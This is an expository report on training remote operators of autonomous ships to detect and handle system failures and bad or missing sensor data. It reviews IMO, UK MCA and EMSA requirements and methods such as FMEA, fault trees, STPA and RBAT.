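# Training remote operators of autonomous ships to handle system failures and bad or missing sensor data

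## The ship, the control centre and the remote operator's job

The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. The code comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes the safety rules for shipping. A ship is a MASS only if autonomous or remote technology augments or replaces work that the crew on board would otherwise do, so more automation on the bridge is not enough by itself. Some or all of that work can move to a remote operations centre (ROC), a place away from the ship from which people run its functions. The remote operator is the qualified person who runs these functions and has to step in when the automation fails.

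IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code at its 111th session in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. The Code is voluntary and applies to cargo ships under SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, but not to high-speed craft, warships or government ships on non-commercial service. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). The committee's next session, MSC 112, is due to re-establish a working group to plan a trial period for the voluntary Code. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) gives the meeting dates as 14 to 18 December 2026, so no decisions are available in early December. Anyone writing a training programme now is working from a text that IMO may well revise before it becomes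 mandatory.

### From a radar echo to the operator's screen

The Code divides navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution. It is technology neutral, so builders choose the hardware. Most designs link sensors, sensor fusion, planning and control software in a chain that engineers call the autonomy stack.

A ship is heading due east when its radar picks up an echo 4 nautical miles away, 30 degrees to the right of the bow. The radar measures only distance and angle relative to the ship, so the software also needs the ship's heading and position to put the echo on a chart. The heading sensor, usually a gyrocompass or a satellite compass, gives a heading of 090 degrees, which puts the echo on a true bearing of 120 degrees. A GNSS receiver (GNSS covers GPS and the other satellite positioning systems) supplies the ship's position.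 An error in either input shifts the echo on the chart. If the heading is two degrees out, the software plots the echo about 260 metres from the vessel that caused it, even though the radar is working correctly.

The next step is sensor fusion. The software follows the echo over successive sweeps of the antenna and works out that the other vessel is moving north at 6 knots. It then looks for the same vessel in other sources, such as AIS and cameras. AIS is the radio system by which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. Those values come from the other ship's own equipment, so any errors in that equipment appear in the AIS data. Cameras help to tell a ferry from a buoy and give a good bearing, but a single camera gives a poor distance. The software merges sources that agree into one track, but if they disagree by too much, it may show two vessels instead of one. All the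 tracks, including the autonomous ship's own position, make up the traffic picture. In a typical design, the later layers work only from that picture, not from the raw sensor data.

The collision-avoidance planner predicts how close the two vessels will come. If *r* is the other vessel's position relative to the ship and *v* its relative velocity, the two are closest after a time *t* = −(*r*·*v*)/|*v*|², at a distance of |*r* + *vt*|. Here they would pass about 125 metres apart in a little over 20 minutes, which is much too close. Under the international collision regulations (COLREG), a power-driven ship must keep clear of another crossing from its starboard side, so the planner produces a route that turns to starboard and passes behind the other vessel.

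A track controller converts that route into a heading order. A heading controller compares the order with the measured heading and sets a rudder angle, while the engine receives a speed or thrust order. The system uses the heading sensor to place the echo and to steer, so a single fault in the sensor affects both tasks.

Much of this also goes ashore, by satellite, mobile network or radio. IMO asks owners to rank the data in advance so that the most important still gets through when capacity drops. If the owner ranks video low, the camera picture may degrade or stop while position and alarms keep arriving. Delays also make the displayed position out of date. At 10 knots a ship covers about 300 metres in a minute, so a screen that has been frozen for a minute shows the ship that far behind its real position. The operator's commands travel back over the same link or a backup.

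### Modes of operation, and the ships now in service

IMO defines a mode of operation as the condition under which a ship's functions run, which can be autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board. In autonomous operation, software determines the control actions under specified conditions without human intervention. In remote operation, a person outside the ship operates the function. The industry also uses the term "supervised" operation. The Code does not list this as a separate mode, but requires the owner to state, for each function, which person or software performs it, who or what supervises it, and where each of them is.

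Control arrangements are defined for each function rather than for the ship as a whole. A ship might follow its track autonomously under supervision from shore, while remote operators run its engines and a deck crew moors it. The arrangement might change between open water and the harbour. A human master is responsible throughout and can work ashore, but must be on board if anyone else is.

Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, writes that the industry's attention has shifted from fully unmanned ships to supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operations. Ships now in service reflect this shift. Reiner (2026), in *Autonomy Offshore*, points out that crewless cargo ships on ocean crossings remain a longer-term prospect. The nearer market is in small uncrewed vessels that survey the seabed and inspect pipelines, cables and wind farms.

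Reach Remote 1 is one of these, a 24-metre vessel that carries a remotely operated underwater vehicle. It began work in April 2025 with a support vessel nearby so people could watch it directly. In October 2025 its owner, Reach Subsea, announced in a stock-exchange notice, *Reach Remote 1* (2025), that it had a Norwegian permit to operate the vessel entirely from shore with no support vessel, and that the vessel had already sailed alone to a job for Shell on the Ormen Lange gas field. It is also approved for Australian and UK waters, according to AGCC's *Reach Subsea receives Letter of Approval for UK operations*. Riviera's *USVs shape the future of subsea surveys* reports that the company Massterly handles the remote navigation. Although Reach Remote 1 is one of the most fully remote vessels at work today, its size puts it well below 500 gross tonnage, and for ships that small IMO only invites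 governments to apply the Code "as far as practicable".

Massterly's other well-known operation has moved only the chief engineer's job ashore. Since February 2026, one person in its centre has supervised three Norwegian vessels at once in a trial: the electric container ship Yara Birkeland and the electric barges Marit and Therese. Bridge teams remain aboard, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. Kongsberg Maritime, which supplies the technology, describes the job ashore as monitoring and controlling power management, ballast water and deck machinery. In July 2026, Marit still had two people on board pending final approval, according to Krogness in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*.

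Elsewhere, a single centre does oversee several crewless vessels. Haagensen's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* (2026) describes coastal surveillance in the Middle East by the company Ocean Infinity, whose shore operators monitor multiple vessels and intervene when required. In September 2026, the survey company OMS opened a centre in Singapore for its long-range uncrewed vessels. The centre employs certified master mariners as pilots, according to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026).

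Training has to fit how the ship is crewed. If there is a crew aboard, a shore engineer can ask someone to go and look at a pump, but the operator of Reach Remote 1 has nobody aboard to ask.

### Operational envelope, degraded state, fallback state

The Code has terms for how far a ship is from the conditions its designers planned for. They are easy to confuse, and an operator who confuses them will misjudge how much margin is left. Suppose the eastbound ship in the earlier example is an uncrewed coastal cargo ship with two radars.

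The **operational envelope** describes the capabilities and limits of the whole ship. IMO expects it to cover the area, the traffic, the weather, the data link, the division of tasks between people and systems, and every reasonably foreseeable degraded state. IMO's template suggests entries such as wind speed, visibility, link delay and a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. Suppose this owner's envelope allows full speed in any visibility when both radars work. With one radar, it limits the ship to 6 knots and requires at least 2 miles of visibility. With none, the ship may not continue its passage.

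The **operational design domain** is the range of conditions in which a single system, such as one radar or the collision-avoidance planner, works as intended. It covers internal events such as component failure as well as sea and weather. IMO expects each autonomous or remotely operated system to be able to detect whether it is inside its domain. This is difficult because a system receiving false data may have nothing to compare it with.

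Now the antenna motor of the first radar fails. That radar is outside its design domain, but the ship is still inside its envelope, which provides for operation with one radar, so the ship slows to 6 knots and carries on. It is in a **degraded state**, which is a deviation from normal that could lead to a fallback state but has not yet done so. The operator should receive an alert for the loss of redundancy. The Code counts everything inside the envelope as "normal operation", so this ship is both degraded and in normal operation. However, it has less margin than before. If fog now cuts visibility to 1 mile, the ship leaves its envelope even though nothing else has broken.

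If the fog holds off but the second radar fails, the ship can no longer stay within its envelope and enters a **fallback state**, which the designers have defined in advance (UK documents say "safe state"). This ship might slow to the lowest speed at which it can still steer, then anchor where the depth allows. A ship may have several such states, and it needs them because stopping is sensible in an empty bay but dangerous in a busy channel. The "fallback response" covers entering the state, staying in it safely and recovering from it. IMO wants all of this to be testable, and wants the ship to notify its operators as it enters the state and while it remains there.

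A system is in an **unsafe state** when it is outside the envelope and not in a fallback state, or when it has exceeded its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident. The example ship could get there in at least two ways. In the first, the software detects the loss of the second radar, but the anchor does not release and the ship drifts. IMO lists an alert for a ship that cannot enter its fallback state, and beyond the fallback states the ship follows a contingency plan, perhaps with a tug. In the second, that radar freezes and keeps sending the same picture, and no software check catches it. The ship then has no working radar and is outside its envelope, but it continues at 6 knots and the operator gets no alert.

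One passage in the Code's chapter on system design uses "fallback state" for a system that keeps operating at reduced performance, which is closer to a degraded state as defined above. Course material should follow the definitions.

### Why the operator has to know how the sensors fail

IMO expects remote operators to be able to interpret the systems' output, supervise the systems, and intervene or override them when required. Operators should also know the state of the data link, which systems they can control and from where, and when conditions are outside the operational envelope. All of this depends on information that has passed through the ship's systems and over the data link.

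An officer on a bridge can also look out of the window, hear the engine and feel the hull move. For an operator ashore, the chart display may take its position from the same receiver as the track controller that steers the ship. If that receiver is wrong, the two positions will still match. Kenneth Vestly, the technician who took the first three-vessel shift at Massterly, told Workboat365 that "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work." A crew gives the operator an independent source of information about the ship, which is missing when the ship is uncrewed.

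Reach Subsea's chief operating officer took a more favourable view, saying that Reach Remote had shown safety and situational awareness equal to or better than those of crewed vessels, and that the Norwegian authorities and the classification society DNV had validated this. That may be right while everything works, since good cameras and radars can cover more than one person can see. But the company's announcement gives no results for operation when sensors fail or give false readings, which is the case that matters for training.

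A failure is announced if the system detects and reports it, and silent if the system does not detect it and so raises no alert. The difference matters more when the operator's display depends on alerts. In SEAMLESS, a research project that Krogness describes, operators see only the most critical information during normal running so that they can watch several ships, and the full view opens when a ship has a problem and alerts them. This suits announced failures well, but a silent failure does not open the full view, so the operator has to find a reason to doubt a display that shows no problem.

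To have a reason to doubt the picture on the display, an operator has to know how it is made. On a display that lays the radar image over the chart, a wrong heading value rotates the whole radar image around the ship's position. An operator who knows this and sees the radar echo of a coastline at an angle to the charted coast will suspect the compass before the radar, and will also doubt the heading the ship is steering by.

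## What regulators and industry standards require operators to know

IMO based the MASS Code's training rules, which take up about a page of chapter 14, on STCW, the international convention on training, certification and watchkeeping for seafarers. Remote operators at every level should hold a qualification no lower than STCW requires, then complete extra training in remote operations and pass an evaluation. They also need enough training to understand how the systems on the ship and in the remote operations centre work, down to their components, so that they can operate them safely. When assigned to a ship, they should become familiar with the equipment, procedures and characteristics relevant to their routine or emergency duties. The ship's mandatory drills should include the people ashore "as appropriate".

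Only one sentence in these training rules mentions drills for "failures of systems". It is in the paragraph on onboard crew and calls for crew and remote operators to practise handling such failures together, so it does not apply to a ship with no crew. The paragraph on remote operators mentions only emergencies. IMO is very unlikely to mean that crewless ships need fewer failure drills, because its manning rules call for enough people, aboard or ashore, to respond effectively when systems fail. But an owner who read the training paragraphs literally could leave failure drills out, and whoever approves the programme should check for that.

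The Code also leaves much to the flag state, the government under whose flag the ship sails. The flag state "may" consider STCW standards for roles ashore, and it may treat the centre as part of the bridge or engine room so that the watchkeeping rules apply there too. Because the Code is voluntary, the rules that bind operators today are mostly national. The UK has published the most detailed national material on what a remote operator should know about failures.

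### The UK rules and the pilot scheme

Under the UK's Workboat Code Edition 3, operators of remotely operated uncrewed vessels need the same training and certificates as people who work on crewed ones. The UK regulator, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA), published a guidance note to the code, *MGN 703* (2024), which lists what operators must complete before they stand a watch ashore. These requirements include training in remote operations, radio, cyber security and company procedures, as well as familiarisation with the particular centre and vessel.

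An annex lists topics for the remote-operations part, which owners should consider where they apply. The topics on failures cover identifying equipment whose failure would be hazardous, responding to nine kinds of failure, from a lost data link to a power cut in the centre, and manoeuvring the vessel with its back-up steering and propulsion. The annex has no pass criteria, so the depth of training on a topic might vary between owners from a single slide to a day in the simulator.

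In June 2025 the agency added a voluntary scheme, MCA's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework*, which does have pass criteria. It covers uncrewed vessels under 24 metres in load line length and under 500 gross tonnage, according to MCA's *Remote Operator Certification Framework* (2025). A companion document, MCA's *Remote Operator Roles and Functions Descriptor* (2025), assumes that operators already hold a seafarer's certificate, control the vessel remotely and can call on engineers for help, but it does not yet define an engineering role. In its introduction to the scheme, MCA (2025) promises a yearly review and confirms that MGN 703 still applies. The scheme is already in use, and the August 2026 list of fully approved providers, MCA's *Generic MASS Remote Operator Training Course* (2026), includes the Royal Navy's Fleet Experimental Squadron and the survey company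 Fugro.

### What a UK trainee must show about failures

The MCA's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework Competency Tables* set out the scheme's content. The volume described here covers the operational level, meaning people who stand a watch but do not act as master. Each numbered item gives a topic, the acceptable kinds of evidence and a pass criterion.

Item 1.08, on the duty to intervene, requires the trainee to explain what an automated system can and cannot do and to recognise when a person must step in. Item 1.12 covers judging whether information reaching the centre is accurate and reliable. To pass, the trainee must assess information critically before acting and recognise when it is not good enough to act on. A trainee who has learned both items should be able to catch the eastbound cargo ship's compass error from the mismatched coastlines. But the MCA does not specify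 what kinds of bad information a provider must present, so a trainee could pass without ever seeing a fault like this.

Two of the eleven items on sensors deal directly with degraded or unreliable sensors. In item 4.09, the trainee identifies when a sensor or its display has degraded. In item 4.11, the trainee recognises unreliable or inaccurate sensor information and does not act on "scanty information". The collision regulations use the same phrase to warn against assumptions based on too little radar data. The phrase fits missing data better than wrong data, because a frozen radar still fills the screen with echoes. Waiting for better information is also risky, because the ship keeps moving under the automation's control.

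The data link gets sixteen items, and those from 2.07 to 2.16 deal mainly with running it and coping when it degrades. Some test knowledge. The trainee explains how a degraded link limits monitoring and control (2.07), what contingencies exist for a weak or lost link (2.09), which data the system sends first when capacity falls (2.14) and what to do after a sustained loss (2.16). Others are tasks:

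- connect the centre to the vessel and verify the link (2.10)
- check that there is enough bandwidth for the planned work, and stop the job if there is not (2.11)
- switch to another communication system (2.12) or channel (2.13), and confirm that it works
- monitor a link as it degrades and follow the procedure (2.15)

Item 2.08 covers radio licences and permits. A degraded link probably gets more space than a degraded sensor because it is easier to test. An instructor can reduce bandwidth and increase delay, while making a simulated sensor give wrong but believable values takes more preparation.

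Items 9.01 to 9.11 deal with failures in general. The first is about failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list how each part of a system can fail and what would follow. MCA expects the trainee to explain FMEA and to apply it during a failure. Since engineers normally do an FMEA long before the voyage, applying it presumably means using the finished analysis to work out what else the failure will affect. The operator therefore needs access to the ship's own analysis, which has to cover sensors that give false values as well as sensors that stop.

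The next items cover alarms (9.02), emergency stops (9.03) and the first response to failures in the centre (9.04) or on the vessel (9.05). Items 9.06 to 9.10 follow a safe state, the UK term for a fallback state, from start to finish. The trainee has to:

- identify when the vessel must enter a safe state (9.06)
- notice and record that it has entered one (9.07)
- put the vessel into a safe state (9.08)
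- explain what to do once it is there (9.09)
- bring it out again (9.10)

For the manual override (item 9.11), trainees only have to explain what it does and identify when to use it. Elsewhere in the tables, they change steering modes and steer by remote control, so they do get practice handling the vessel. But no item requires them to take control from automation that is still issuing commands, as they would have to if it were steering by a false heading. The tables' steering and propulsion section also has no equivalent of the back-up steering exercise in the older guidance note, so a course built only on the newer tables could include less practice with back-up controls.

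Item 10.03 lists spoofing and jamming as security incidents, along with piracy, bomb threats and stowaways. Jamming blocks the satellite signal, and the receiver usually reports that it has lost its position. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, so the receiver may report a wrong position as valid. The trainee passes by following the procedure in both cases.

Several of the practical items, including 9.03 to 9.05, 9.08 and 9.10, have the same criterion. It works for an announced failure, because the operator can tell from the alarm which procedure to open. When a failure is silent, the hard part is realising that any procedure applies, and an assessor who checks only whether the trainee followed the steps will not test that. The generic emergency checklists in MCA's *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025) have a similar gap. They cover fire, flooding, grounding, cyber incidents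 and loss of control, among other emergencies, but none begins with a sensor giving wrong values. The cyber incident checklist comes closest, as it includes a check that the navigational equipment works. MCA does say the checklists are not exhaustive and that providers may develop specific ones to suit their exercises.

For almost every item, a provider may use "one or more" of four kinds of evidence: an approved training programme, simulator training, practical training or an examination. Under this wording, a written exam alone could count as proof that someone can put a vessel into a safe state, although the training descriptor requires assessment methods that suit the skill. Anyone judging a course should ask which method the provider used for each failure item.

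### What MCA reserves for managers

The second volume of MCA's *Competency Tables*, written for the management level, covers operators who act as master. Its sensor requirements are stricter. The candidate must promptly identify faults and unreliable output (5.02) and recognise when automated sensor systems are giving the watchkeeper too little information (5.04). The candidate must also act when automated control has exceeded safe limits (8.03). Item 9.01 requires knowledge of the automated responses to failures in the ship and the centre, and to pass, the candidate must correctly identify and verify those responses.

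Management item 9.01 is the closest the UK scheme comes to requiring operators to know how the software normally reacts to a failure, and it applies only to managers. The person watching the screen when a sensor goes wrong may well hold only the operational certificate. MGN 703 says that a master who is not on watch should be readily available, but this helps only if the watchkeeper calls, and a watchkeeper who doesn't know how the software normally reacts may see nothing unusual. An owner using the UK scheme would do well to teach item 9.01 to everyone who stands a watch.

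### The European study

*Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* (CMOROC), a study commissioned by the European Maritime Safety Agency, is the fullest proposal for larger ships. Jung, Harre and colleagues (2023) looked at a container feeder, a passenger and vehicle ferry and a bulk carrier, with and without crew. They used interviews, workshops and observations on ships to identify operators' tasks, then the competences those tasks require, and then developed a curriculum.

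The study defines a malfunction as a situation that is not an emergency but can become one. Examples include blackout, steering failure and the failure of sensors or automation devices, while loss of the data link is classed as an emergency. The operator decides when a malfunction has become an emergency, and acts on contingency plans written for that ship. If an alarm goes off during a difficult manoeuvre such as berthing, a second person should handle it. In a serious case, an emergency response team takes control from a separate station so that the incident does not affect the centre's other ships. The study also allows for a ship shutting itself down and anchoring when its automation fails, and requires that the centre be able to override this.

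A separate volume, *CMOROC Appendix E* (Jung, Harre et al., 2023), grades each competence, with grades from 2 to 5 for navigators and engineers. Grade 2 mostly goes with verbs such as "explain", 3 with "apply" or "operate", 4 with "analyse" or "assess" and 5 with "evaluate". A navigator at the operational level must assess the reliability of sensor values (4), interpret errors correctly (4), keep track of the situation with limited sensors (3) and take over manual control "in all situations" (4). The manual control requirement is much stronger than the MCA's requirement to explain the override.

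The same navigator needs only grade 2 for the basics of automation, its limitations and the possible malfunctions of critical equipment. This is a weakness in the design, because an operator judging whether a position is believable has to work out which sensors produced it and what the software did with their data. Being able to explain automation in general may not be enough for that. The senior engineer's table includes plausibility checks on the ship's systems at grade 5, using a digital twin (a computer model of the ship). Navigators would benefit from a simpler version of this exercise.

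The study proposes 15 weeks of basic training and 15 weeks in service. It describes each module's learning outcomes, exercises, simulator training, hours and examinations. The MCA's operational course lasts at least 40 hours. The two are not strictly comparable, because the European tables are for ships of 30 metres or more and include engineers and system administrators, but the difference is still very large. Jung and colleagues offer their curricula as proposals for discussion and accept that too little is known about future demands to write final guidelines.

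### Does the operator have to be a seafarer first?

IMO makes STCW the minimum. Jung and colleagues nearly agree, finding STCW qualifications "fully necessary (with very few exceptions)" for monitoring a ship and intervening. They reason that because the centre takes complete control, its operators need everything required to run the ship, even if a crew is there to help.

This argument is strong when it comes to failures. Deck officers have learned to apply the collision regulations in real traffic, as someone must when the collision-avoidance planner stops, and to fix the position another way when GNSS fails. They also know that compasses have errors. The MCA can keep its course to 40 hours because its candidates already have these skills.

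One argument against requiring sea time is that the job is different. Jung and colleagues write that operators are becoming supervisors of systems and will need different competences. People also learn at sea to rely on cues that are missing ashore. The study mentions technicians who notice a change in an engine's sound before any instrument shows a problem, and an operator ashore needs some substitute for that. An STCW watchkeeping certificate also takes at least a year of sea service, even within an approved programme, and if crews shrink, there will be fewer berths in which to earn it. A critic could reasonably argue that some of that year would be better spent practising sensor failures in a simulator.

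The UK takes a middle position, requiring operators to be qualified mariners but not necessarily STCW officers. The MCA accepts STCW certificates, Workboat Code certificates and certain fishing-vessel certificates. This does not conflict with the MASS Code, which applies to vessels this small only as far as practicable.

The evidence does not settle the dispute. The European study started largely from the work crews do on ships today, so it predictably found a need for today's qualifications. It did not compare certificated officers with people trained only for remote work. A fair test would give both groups the same undetected sensor fault and measure how long each took to notice it and regain control.

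For now, it seems sensible to require remote operators to hold a seafarer's certificate for any vessel that meets other traffic. But the certificate is not evidence that they understand the ship's software. A master with twenty years at sea will know that a wrong compass heading is dangerous, but not whether a particular ship's controller will respond by switching to a second compass, using the last good heading or steering by the wrong one.

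### How deep the knowledge has to go

Two industry documents, neither of them law, cover similar topics. DNV publishes a competence standard for operators in remote control centres, DNV-ST-0324. Version 8 of the UK industry's code of practice for autonomous ships, published in November 2024, has a chapter on training. An owner who builds a course on either document should check whether it covers the points in this table, which compares the regulators' documents with the European study.

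| Document | Knowledge of the automation | Missing or wrong sensor data | Taking manual control | Ship-specific training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO, MASS Code chapter 14 | Understand systems and components well enough to operate them safely | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Familiarisation on assignment to the ship |
| MCA, MGN 703 | Explain the limits of automated navigation and the automated emergency functions | Monitor sensors, judge reliability, act on degradation or loss | Explain the override; manoeuvre on back-up systems | Required before the first watch |
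| MCA, 2025 operational level | Explain capabilities and limits; recognise when to intervene | Recognise degraded or unreliable sensors | Explain the override; change steering modes | Left to the owner or operator |
| MCA, 2025 management level | Identify and verify automated responses to failures | Promptly identify faults and unreliable output | Act when automation exceeds safe limits | Left to the owner or operator |
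| Jung and colleagues, CMOROC (navigator, operational level) | Explain basics and limitations (grade 2) | Assess the reliability of sensor values (grade 4) | Take over "in all situations" (grade 4) | Contingency plans written for each ship |

None of the documents in the table specifies how deeply an operator must understand the software's reaction to bad input. IMO's test is whether the operator can run the systems safely, but it doesn't define how much knowledge that takes. MCA's management item requires the right kind of knowledge without specifying which failures it must cover. The European grades describe how people should be able to apply their knowledge, but not which facts about the software they need. Jung and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, writing that nobody can derive the exact tasks of monitoring the automation without knowing how it functions.

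In practice, this leaves the matter to ship-specific familiarisation. Some of this training has to be ship-specific, because two ships can react differently to the same failed compass and a general standard cannot list every design. But a standard could require the owner to establish how the ship reacts when each input fails, and to test operators on it. Without such a rule, familiarisation can mean an afternoon with the manuals, and an auditor would have little ground to object.

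A trainer can fill the gap by adding the requirement to the ship's own course. For the eastbound cargo ship, one objective might read: "The heading sensor stops, freezes or drifts by two degrees. For each case, state what the ship will do next, which alert, if any, will appear, and which controls will still work." Every other input needs a similar objective. The correct answers will have to come from the ship's failure analysis and software tests.

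## Listing the failures a particular ship can have

The owner should already have many of those answers. Chapter 7 of the MASS Code calls for a risk assessment of the ship's autonomous and remotely operated functions, including those in the remote operations centre. IMO expects the assessment to cover random, systematic and systemic hazards. A random failure happens when a part wears out or breaks, such as when a radar motor burns out. A systematic failure comes from poor work, such as a programming error or a badly fitted sensor. A systemic failure comes from the structure of the system, often from a dependency nobody noticed, and can occur even when every part works.

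The assessment also has to consider events that affect several systems at once. If the owner changes how the ship will operate, the affected part of the assessment needs repeating. IMO gives the example of a centre that was approved for one ship and then takes on a second.

A trainer should ask for the full assessment, not a summary, and check that it matches the ship's current software. Engineers write these documents to get a design approved, so an entry may end with "operator intervenes". The trainer then has to work out what the operator would see at that point and what they would need to do.

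### What each method finds and misses

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a component's failure and works forward to its consequences. The heading sensor on the eastbound cargo ship can stop, freeze or read a constant two degrees high, and each of these failures gets its own row. This makes an FMEA the easiest place to start a list of things to teach. But it normally considers one failure at a time and covers only the failures of listed components. It may therefore miss the problem when a planner does exactly what a bad specification requires, because the planner itself has not failed.

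To build a fault tree, engineers start with an accident, such as a collision, and work backwards through its possible causes. They join causes with "or" when any one is enough and with "and" when all must occur together. The tree shows which combinations of failures can lead to the accident, and it can include probabilities. Suppose each of two compasses has a 1% chance of failing on a voyage. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. But if 5% of the failures have a cause that disables both compasses, such as a shared power supply, the chance is about 0.0005 + 0.0095², or 6 in 10,000, which is six times the estimate from a tree that leaves out the shared cause.

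Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, describe fault trees as especially effective for systems that are mostly hardware. Software is harder to include because a programming error has no steady failure rate and causes a failure only under certain circumstances.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a control problem. The analysts decide which losses to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation, and work out how each could happen. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time.

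By listing unsafe commands, STPA identifies accidents in which nothing has broken. Suppose the cargo ship's planner orders a turn to starboard to pass behind the other vessel. At the same moment, the shore operator sees the two vessels converging and reduces thrust. With less water flowing past the rudder, the ship turns more slowly than the planner assumed, and the gap closes. The planner and rudder have worked as intended, and the operator has done what they were supposed to do. An FMEA would probably have no row for this, whereas STPA would list "thrust reduced during an avoiding turn" as an unsafe command.

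STPA has gaps too. It gives no frequencies, and analysts can find interactions only between the controllers they drew in the diagram. A trainer should check that the diagram includes the shore operator and any second workstation that can send commands. Neurohr and colleagues cite a literature review that found STPA was the only method researchers had applied with explicit attention to communication between ship and shore. A ship with only an FMEA may therefore have little on record about its data link and control centre.

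Neurohr and colleagues propose a database of hazards for control centres, so that owners do not have to start again with every ship. The database is still a concept, but a training department could build something similar on a small scale. A power cut in the centre is the same event whichever ship is connected, so the department can reuse its description, but it has to establish separately how each ship reacts.

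### Announced and silent failures

Each row on the trainer's list needs one more piece of information, which is how the operator would find out. There are three possibilities:

- **Announced and handled by the system.** One of the cargo ship's two radars stops, and the ship slows down as its envelope requires. The operator has to understand the new limits and check that the ship is keeping to them.
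- **Announced and handed to the operator.** The planner reports that it cannot find a safe route. The operator has to understand the situation quickly and act.
- **Silent.** A radar freezes without an alert, so the operator has to notice the problem first.

Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues (2025), in *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description*, similarly distinguish "annunciated" from "unannunciated" failures. The unannunciated category includes silent failures and also those where the information is misleading, incomplete or late. Trainers should include all of these in practice, since the operator cannot rely on the alert in any of them.

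The class of each row depends on what would raise the alert. If the faulty system has to report its own fault, the alert may never come, because the same software error can disable the fault check. A system that receives data from the faulty one can catch some errors. A thruster controller, for example, can reject an order that is late, corrupted or out of range, but it will accept a wrong order that arrives on time, intact and within range. To catch that error, a person or another system has to compare the ship's actual movement with its intended movement.

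### What SAFEMASS and RBAT say about the operator

The European Maritime Safety Agency has commissioned two projects that apply this kind of analysis to ships run from shore. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020), from the second part of the SAFEMASS project, examines three imaginary uncrewed container ships on a route between Sweden and Denmark. The ships were identical, each 80 metres long, and one bridge operator and one engine operator supervised all three. Eight specialists met for two days in October 2019 to identify hazards. Their log has 50 entries, and the team used 45 of them to build a fault tree for a failure to avoid a collision.

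The tree has five main branches. The ship can fail to detect an object, analyse the situation, plan an action or carry it out, or the shore centre can lose its ability to supervise. In the first four, the operator can usually fail in two ways, either by not noticing that the system has failed or by noticing but being unable to do its job.

Failures that raise no alert were a major concern. An operator with three ships cannot watch everything, so whether anyone notices a missed object depends partly on which ship the operator is looking at. An alert does not solve the problem, because the operator relies largely on the same sensors as the software. In one example, a weak radar echo appears in high seas and then vanishes, and the operator has to search a large area by camera. The hardest case is when the ship detects and analyses everything correctly but fails to carry out the manoeuvre. The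 operator then has the least time and the most to do, starting with identifying all the surrounding vessels.

Øie and colleagues calculated no probabilities, because they had no valid data and did not consider expert estimates reliable. Their list of participants includes experienced deck officers but nobody described as a working remote operator. The study therefore does not show how often operators miss a failure. But it usefully separates failing to notice a fault from failing to cope with it, because a trainee who misses faults needs different practice from one who notices them but then handles the ship badly.

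DNV developed RBAT, a more recent method, for EMSA. EMSA wanted a common tool because flag states might otherwise interpret the approval process differently and accept different levels of safety. Analysts take one function, such as adjusting speed, and combine eight ways it can go wrong with six kinds of cause. That gives 48 combinations per function, although many are equivalent or harmless. The analysts then ask what would prevent an accident in each case.

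The scale for those safeguards shows how much a design depends on its operator. Fault handling built into the system is normally rated "moderate" at most. One effective independent safeguard raises the rating to "medium", two to "high", three to "very high" and four to "extremely high". In a worked example, the ship has no valid voyage plan and could run aground. Kvinnesland and colleagues count two independent safeguards. The collision and grounding avoidance system may stop the ship, or the operator may notice the danger on the camera, radar or chart. They propose a third, a grounding alarm from the electronic chart, but do not count it because it might fail from the same cause as the avoidance system. The rating is therefore "high", but it would be "medium" without the operator.

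The type of supervision also affects the rating, which falls by one level in many scenarios if operators only respond to alerts instead of watching continuously. These ratings are judgements built into the method, not measurements of how well operators perform. Still, an owner who has claimed credit for an operator's vigilance should be able to show that the operator has practised it.

RBAT also gives an example of a chain of fallbacks, from an automatic avoiding manoeuvre through joystick control to an emergency shutdown of the thrusters. For most navigation failures, Kvinnesland and colleagues do not count the later steps as safeguards. Operators can still steer the ship, but they won't use the joystick unless they first see a need to. More joystick practice will therefore do little for these failures, so training time should be spent on recognising them.

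### Failures that can happen when the inputs are good

Missing and false sensor data cause many failures, but a ship can also get into trouble when every input is correct. A trainer can use the cases below to check the ship's failure analysis for gaps.

The planner may find no safe route. In one SAFEMASS scenario, a ship has to give way to a vessel approaching from starboard. A second vessel on the same course and speed blocks the turn to starboard, and a third is behind it. A good planner will report the problem and hand it over to the operator, perhaps with little time left. The operator needs to know beforehand whether the ship will hold its course, slow down or stop until the operator responds.

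A planner can also switch back and forth between two routes that score almost equally, because a small change in another vessel's movement can change which route scores higher at every update. The ship then makes small turns that other mariners cannot interpret, although the collision regulations call for changes large enough to be obvious. Each route is acceptable on its own, so there may be no alert. An operator is more likely to spot this by watching how the planned route changes than by watching the ship's heading.

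The collision regulations leave a lot to judgement, and programmers have to turn them into calculations. Øie and colleagues warn that a planner may give the wrong weight to rules that conflict. The mistake can also come earlier, when the software classifies the other vessel. If a trawler is fishing and the software classifies it as an ordinary cargo ship, the software may plan for the trawler to keep clear when the autonomous ship should do so. This failure is silent if the software assigns high confidence to its classification.

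Some situations fall outside what the planner was designed to handle. A sailing regatta may be too complicated to predict, and the software may not be able to tell a kayak from floating timber. The ship should report that it has reached its limits, but it can only do so if it detects the situation. For example, a radar-based collision alarm will not go off for a kayak that does not show on radar.

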